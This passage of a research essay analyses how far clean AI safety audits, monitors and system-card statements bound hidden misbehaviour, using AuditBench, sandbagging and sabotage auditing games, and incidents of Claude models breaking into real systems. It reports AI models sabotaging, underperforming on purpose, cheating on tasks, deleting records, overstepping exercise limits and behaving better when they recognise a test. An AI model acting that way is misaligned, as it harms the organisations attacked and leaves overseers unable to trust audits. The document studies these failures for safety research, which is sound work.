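| 35.5% (all models, chat only) | 13.9% | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| 58.0% (all models, best tool) | 9.5% | 10.4% | 13.0% |
| 86.6% (easiest models, best tool) | 3.2% | 3.6% | 4.6% |

In the top right cell, a clean audit slightly raises the probability of a hidden behaviour, because the audit flags models without one more often than models with one. In the other cells, the detection rate matters more than the false-positive rate. Even an audit with no false positives provides little reassurance if it misses 42% of hidden behaviours.

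The starting probability of 20% is an assumption, but the strength of the evidence does not depend on it. With a detection rate of 58% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a clean result is 0.90/0.42, or 2.1, times as probable without a hidden behaviour as with one. A likelihood ratio of this kind also measures the value of a clean benchmark. The clean audit would lower a starting probability of 50% to 32%, or one of 2% to 0.9%. A positive result from the same audit is stronger evidence, because it is 5.8 times as probable with a hidden behaviour as without one. It would raise the probability from 20% to 59%.

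A clean audit would lower the probability from 20% to 1% only if the detection rate were about 96%. In AuditBench, even the best tool did not reach that rate on the easiest group of models.

### Models with nothing planted

The false-positive rate of 10% is also an assumption. Researchers can't measure it with AuditBench because all of the benchmark's models have a planted behaviour. The agent also has to make ten guesses every time, so it can't declare a model clean. To measure false positives, researchers need to include models with nothing planted and let the auditor say that there is nothing to find.

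Naming a behaviour within ten guesses is also different from flagging a model. An auditor might flag a model for odd behaviour without identifying its source, or include the right answer among ten guesses without being confident enough to flag the model, so the detection rate could be higher or lower than 58%. Some guesses might also be right by luck, since flattery is a reasonable guess about almost any chatbot. Running the same agent on the original Llama model would show how often its guesses include each behaviour when nobody has planted it.

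Two auditing games included benign models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could distinguish models that deliberately underperformed on tests from models that did not. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The table shows the error rates with 95% intervals.

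| Game | Models with the behaviour flagged | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Underperformance, first phase | 1 of 2 (1% to 99%) | 3 of 3 (29% to 100%) |
| Sabotage, human auditor with AI agent | 3 of 3 (29% to 100%) | 0 of 2 (0% to 84%) |

In the first phase of the underperformance game, the auditors cleared only one model, and that model did underperform. In a second phase, when they were allowed to train the models, they identified the one they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. The opposing team had given the benign models odd habits to cause false alarms, so ordinary models might cause fewer. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate detection rates.

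The sabotage game had a perfect result, but its saboteurs had no training in concealment, and the result depended on a human auditor. The AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, but its average scores and written report revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage, but averaging the scores hid that evidence. The auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An audit's summary statistics can therefore show no sign of sabotage even when its transcripts contain clear evidence of it.

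Treutlein and colleagues note that the benign models in their game behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. The AI agent would have caught all three saboteurs without help if they had been compared with a released model. The auditor considered sabotage possible but less than 50% likely for the benign models, and so could have flagged them too under a lower threshold.

These games do not show whether a false-positive rate of 10% is realistic. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, auditors would need to test at least 29 benign models without a false alarm. To show with the same confidence that a detection rate is above 95%, they would need to test at least 59 models with planted behaviours and miss none.

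### Repeated audits of the same model

Repeating an audit, like repeating a red-team campaign, helps less if it tends to miss the same models each time. With a detection rate of 58% and no false alarms, three audits that found nothing would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 20% to 1.8% if they were independent, but only to 9.5% if they all missed the same behaviours.

The AuditBench results lie between these extremes. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. A model that the agent missed once is probably one of the harder ones, so repeated runs on one model are not independent evidence. Suppose the detection rate with the best tool is 84.6% for document-trained models and 31.4% for the others, and that a hidden behaviour is equally likely to be in either group. Three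 clean runs then lower the probability of a hidden behaviour to 3.9%. The actual figure would be higher, since each group also includes easier and harder behaviours.

Adding a different tool can help more than repeating the same one. With Petri's summaries, the agent detected the tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs. If runs on this behaviour are independent, two runs with chat alone would find it about 46% of the time, while one run with chat alone and one with the summaries would find it about 74% of the time. The summaries made the agent worse at finding the concern for animal welfare, so neither setting could replace the other.

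The same dependence makes the published detection rates less precise than they would be if the runs were independent. With 896 independent runs, the standard error of the 58% figure would be about 1.6 percentage points. If the agent always found some behaviours and never found the others, the runs would be only as informative as 14 observations, one per behaviour, and the standard error would be about 13 points.

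### Planted behaviours and natural ones

A detection rate measured on planted behaviours applies to a real audit only if the planted behaviours are actually present and real hidden behaviours are about as easy to find. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked whether the planted behaviours were present in 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and if the 95% interval for the difference between its rate and that of ordinary Qwen3-14B lay above 20 percentage points.

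Seven of the 13 models passed, but the other six may still have the planted behaviour to some degree. For example, a model trained to flatter users could fail because the original model already flatters them. The 58% figure comes from the larger Llama models, which all showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did, but that is a less demanding test. If some planted behaviours are barely present, AuditBench's figures understate how often auditors find the clear ones.

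Natural behaviours could be either harder or easier to find than planted ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its activations, so Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that behaviours with more diffuse origins would be harder to find. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs also sabotaged some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform need not reason about it. A model that decides to underperform may reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

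The first version of AuditBench included an unplanted behaviour. Because of an error in the training data, many of the models learned to continue past the end of their answers and invent the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this later, when they used a language model to scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unintended behaviours and 20.3% contained invented replies. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The invented replies were frequent and easy to recognise, so finding them is only weak evidence that such a scan would detect rare or subtle side effects.

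Kane and colleagues tested their audit method on both natural and planted behaviours. They train a small part of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will learn it more easily. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models that passed the check from ordinary Qwen3-14B.

Kane and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Training 5% of the adjustable weights produced this behaviour 64% as strongly as training all of them. For two other behaviours, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. They chose these as controls because a large search had found no prompts that trigger them, so the comparison relies on a claim of absence. The method also requires auditors to guess which behaviour to test for, and Kane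 and colleagues have not established its error rates.

Failures that were not planted could also serve as positive controls. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes advanced models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. But researchers know about these failures because some method has already detected them, so testing audits on them would probably overstate how well auditors find undiscovered failures.

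Researchers can also create the conditions for misalignment without choosing the behaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom study models that learn to cheat on training tasks and then misbehave in unrelated situations. They have released some of these models, which other researchers could use to test audits. Such tests would come closer to ordinary training, but researchers would still have to establish which behaviours each model has before they could count the ones an audit missed.

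Whatever controls researchers use, a model that acted to mislead its auditors would lower the detection rate below the measured one.

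## Absence claims about deployed AI models

Developers who audit a model before release do not know which hidden behaviours it has, if any. They usually publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, safety tests and limitations. System cards often state that a test or monitor found nothing, but the evidence for these statements varies greatly.

### What developers write when they find nothing

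Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that monitoring of Mythos 5.1's use inside the company "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), overt malice or long-term deception. It also reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads during a task. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and none succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself.

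Two more examples come from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the exercises were connected to the internet by mistake.

| Finding | Method | Cases | Control given with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbagging, malice or long-term deception | Monitoring of internal use | No number in the executive summary | None in the executive summary |
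| No successful prompt injection against Fable 5.1 itself | Automated attacker | 2,826 requests | The same attacker often succeeded against an older model |
| Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" | Reading transcripts, rerunning parts of them, questioning the models, examining activations | 4 incidents (7 runs) | None in the summary |
| No other incidents as severe | Two-stage automated scan | About 481 million transcripts | The scan found the four known incidents again |

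The prompt-injection result is reported in the most detail. If the 2,826 requests were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.11% on the attacker's success rate. If all requests in a scenario gave the same result, they would count as at most 40 independent cases, and the bound would be about 7%.

A safety classifier diverted about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the attacks succeeded on about 89% of those, so the attacker clearly works. But the classifier may have left Fable 5.1 with the attacks least likely to work. On a separate benchmark, four of 5,471 attacks on Fable 5.1 itself succeeded, or 0.07%. At that rate, 2,826 independent requests would produce no successes about 13% of the time, so seeing none does not show that the model is immune.

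The card also reports no successful attacks in 110 web-browsing scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in ten of the 110. Those ten scenarios provide most of the evidence about the safeguards, because attacks failed in the other 100 even without them. Stopping the attacks in all ten is compatible with safeguards that fail in up to 26% of such scenarios.

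The monitoring result is harder to interpret because monitors may detect deception less often than careless rule-breaking. They caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and committing similar lapses in fewer than 0.01% of the completions they checked, so they can detect some rare misconduct. But Anthropic also ranks this model among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

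Testing part of a monitoring system does not provide a detection rate for the whole system. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

The scan for further incidents found all four known incidents in a small positive control. This shows, with 95% confidence, that it detects at least 47% of similar incidents. If there were five further incidents, a scan with that detection rate would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. The result therefore rules out five or more undiscovered incidents in the scanned transcripts with at least 90% confidence.

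That calculation assumes that undiscovered incidents are as easy to find as the known ones. All four known incidents came from exercises built by one outside company, and Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the scan. In an earlier search, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents in July. It later discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident.

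Some absence claims compare a model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, notes that the company had judged Fable 5's alignment risk to be very low and says that Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties". Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins, including one by Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. By September, Anthropic rated alignment risk as low rather than very low.

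Opus 5 may well have been no worse than Fable 5, and it behaved better in later tests. But showing that a model is no worse than its predecessor provides little reassurance if the developer misjudged the predecessor. Trials that compare a new drug only with an established one have a similar weakness.

### What outsiders can check

In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian institute Simula compared the June 2026 card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some of these results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Simula found similar practices across the industry, and rated Anthropic as more informative than its competitors about comparisons with other models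 and about test data that had leaked into training.

Simula also objects to reassuring summaries of mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models describes Mythos 5's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8's, which is an equivalence claim without a margin. According to Simula, the same card reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Both statements can be true, because an overall assessment can stay about the same while one behaviour gets much worse.

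In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work. Cotra acknowledges that this has limits. When Cotra's own team investigated a recent incident, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

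Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or falsify its safety claims. If Cotra is right, developers will first have to make their claims more precise. A bounded absence claim would help with both proposals, because it specifies the evidence that would count against it and the evidence a reader needs to see.

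Anthropic does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). The company is therefore giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR is also investigating the four break-ins. This access partly answers the complaint that outsiders cannot see the evidence, but not the complaint that the claims are vague, because even an evaluator with full access needs to know what rate of misbehaviour would contradict a claim.

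Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability also need a margin. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. In one exercise behind that judgement, expert teams used the model to write research reports, none of which scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the judgement but asks what result would have crossed the threshold. Readers cannot tell how close the model came without knowing what that result is.

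### A statement rewritten as a bounded claim

Anthropic's statement about concealment describes four past incidents, so it needs no allowance for sampling error. But a reader may want to know whether Claude would conceal evidence in the next such incident, and that requires a bounded claim. The introduction and summary of Anthropic's assessment supply some of the entries:

1. **Property and measure (partly supplied).** Anthropic describes how it examined the transcripts but does not define concealment. Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers said that no outside observer would see its answers. A broad definition might cover either behaviour.
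2. **Smallest rate that matters (open).** Concealment could make a break-in much harder to stop, so a developer might choose a rate as low as 5% of incidents.
3. **Positive controls and detection rate (open).** Researchers could insert attempts at concealment into similar transcripts and count how many the reviewers notice.
4. **Independent cases (supplied).** There were seven runs, but four of them were of the same exercise and attacked the same target. Four is therefore a safer number than seven. Anthropic had examined only three of the four incidents in depth.
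5. **Bound (calculated from the other entries).** With perfect detection, no concealment in four independent incidents gives a 95% upper bound of 53%. Counting all seven runs as independent would give 35%, and counting only the three incidents examined in depth would give 63%.
6. **Inputs and model versions (supplied).** The incidents happened in hacking exercises with accidental internet access and without the safeguards that released models have. They involved an early version of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

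The bounded claim is then that, in exercises of this kind, these models conceal evidence in at most 53% of break-ins. This assumes that reviewers detect every attempt at concealment and that all four models conceal evidence at the same rate. If reviewers detect only 80% of attempts, the bound rises to 66%. If they detect only half, there is no bound, because even a model that always concealed evidence would have a 6% chance of going undetected in all four incidents.

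Detection may be imperfect. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This result does not give a detection rate for Anthropic's reviewers, because the monitors were not looking for concealment and the reviewers used several other methods.

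The way Anthropic found the incidents could also bias the sample. The first stage of its scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. If a model had disguised those signs, the incident would have been less likely to enter the sample.

To show that the rate of concealment is below 5%, researchers would need at least 59 independent incidents without concealment, even if their detection were perfect. They cannot wait for 59 real break-ins, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulations.

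The model version matters because safeguards can differ between products and change over time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two newer models are again the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a bound for one may not apply to the other. The June card's changelog also records a change to one of Fable 5's safeguards two days after publication.

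### Errors that remain after more runs

Researchers can copy a language model, restart it from any point in a transcript and change one piece of evidence, none of which is possible with patients. For example, the internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most reruns. The original outcome was apparently lucky, and that transcript alone would have made the model look safer than it was.

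Anthropic also used reruns to test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, as it had repeatedly written. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly continued to attack. It stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Its stated belief was therefore a poor explanation of the attacks.

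With enough runs, researchers can make the sampling error as small as they like. But the result may still be wrong if the model behaves differently in the test than in use. If the test shifts the measured rate by a fixed amount, the bias, the typical error is about

√{bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*},

where *p* is the rate in the test and *n* is the number of independent runs. Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows.

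An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how large the bias could be. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

Suppose an audit used only the version with the extra line, and the real rate was 34%. Increasing the runs from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the standard error from 2.6 percentage points to 0.26, but the estimate would still be about 27 points too low. These figures come from one task, and peralice describes the work as very tentative. The version without the line may also look like a test, so 34% is not necessarily the rate in ordinary use.

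Evaluations can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing what the evaluation was measuring changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

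This may explain part of the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line identifies the test as a benchmark and also states that it measures behaviour. It also means auditors cannot assume a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, so they need to measure the effect for each model and type of test.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that confusing wording and incomplete results in the card for Mythos 5.2 make it unclear how often the model recognises tests, and that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on its behaviour. On a plain reading of the card, a judge examined transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit and, in 43% of them, linked a concrete choice the model made to internal signs that it was treating the situation as a test. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%.

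Suppose such an audit found no cases of some behaviour, but recognising the test had suppressed that behaviour in those 43% of transcripts. Only the other 57% would be informative, and if they were a fair sample, the upper bound on the behaviour's rate would be about 1.75 times as high as the one calculated from all the transcripts. If the model recognised exactly those scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, the audit would provide no bound.

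Researchers can sometimes estimate this bias by intervening on the model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic tried inhibiting the internal representations associated with being tested. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without the intervention can show how much those representations affect its behaviour, but it cannot rule out that recognising a test also has effects through other parts of the model.

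A test can also be unrepresentative even if the model does not recognise it as a test. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives an example from biology. Finding errors inserted into a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that a model can help a user work out why an experiment failed. For the same reason, a model that cannot find the inserted errors might still be able to help.

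Repeating existing tests cannot reveal a problem that auditors have not thought to test for. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the break-ins. The company had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, five independent runs would have had a more than 99.9% chance of revealing the behaviour, but the earlier tests might have missed it however many times they were run.

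Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time. Each time, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. More runs of this simulation would give a more precise rate but would not show whether the models would act the same way in a real environment.
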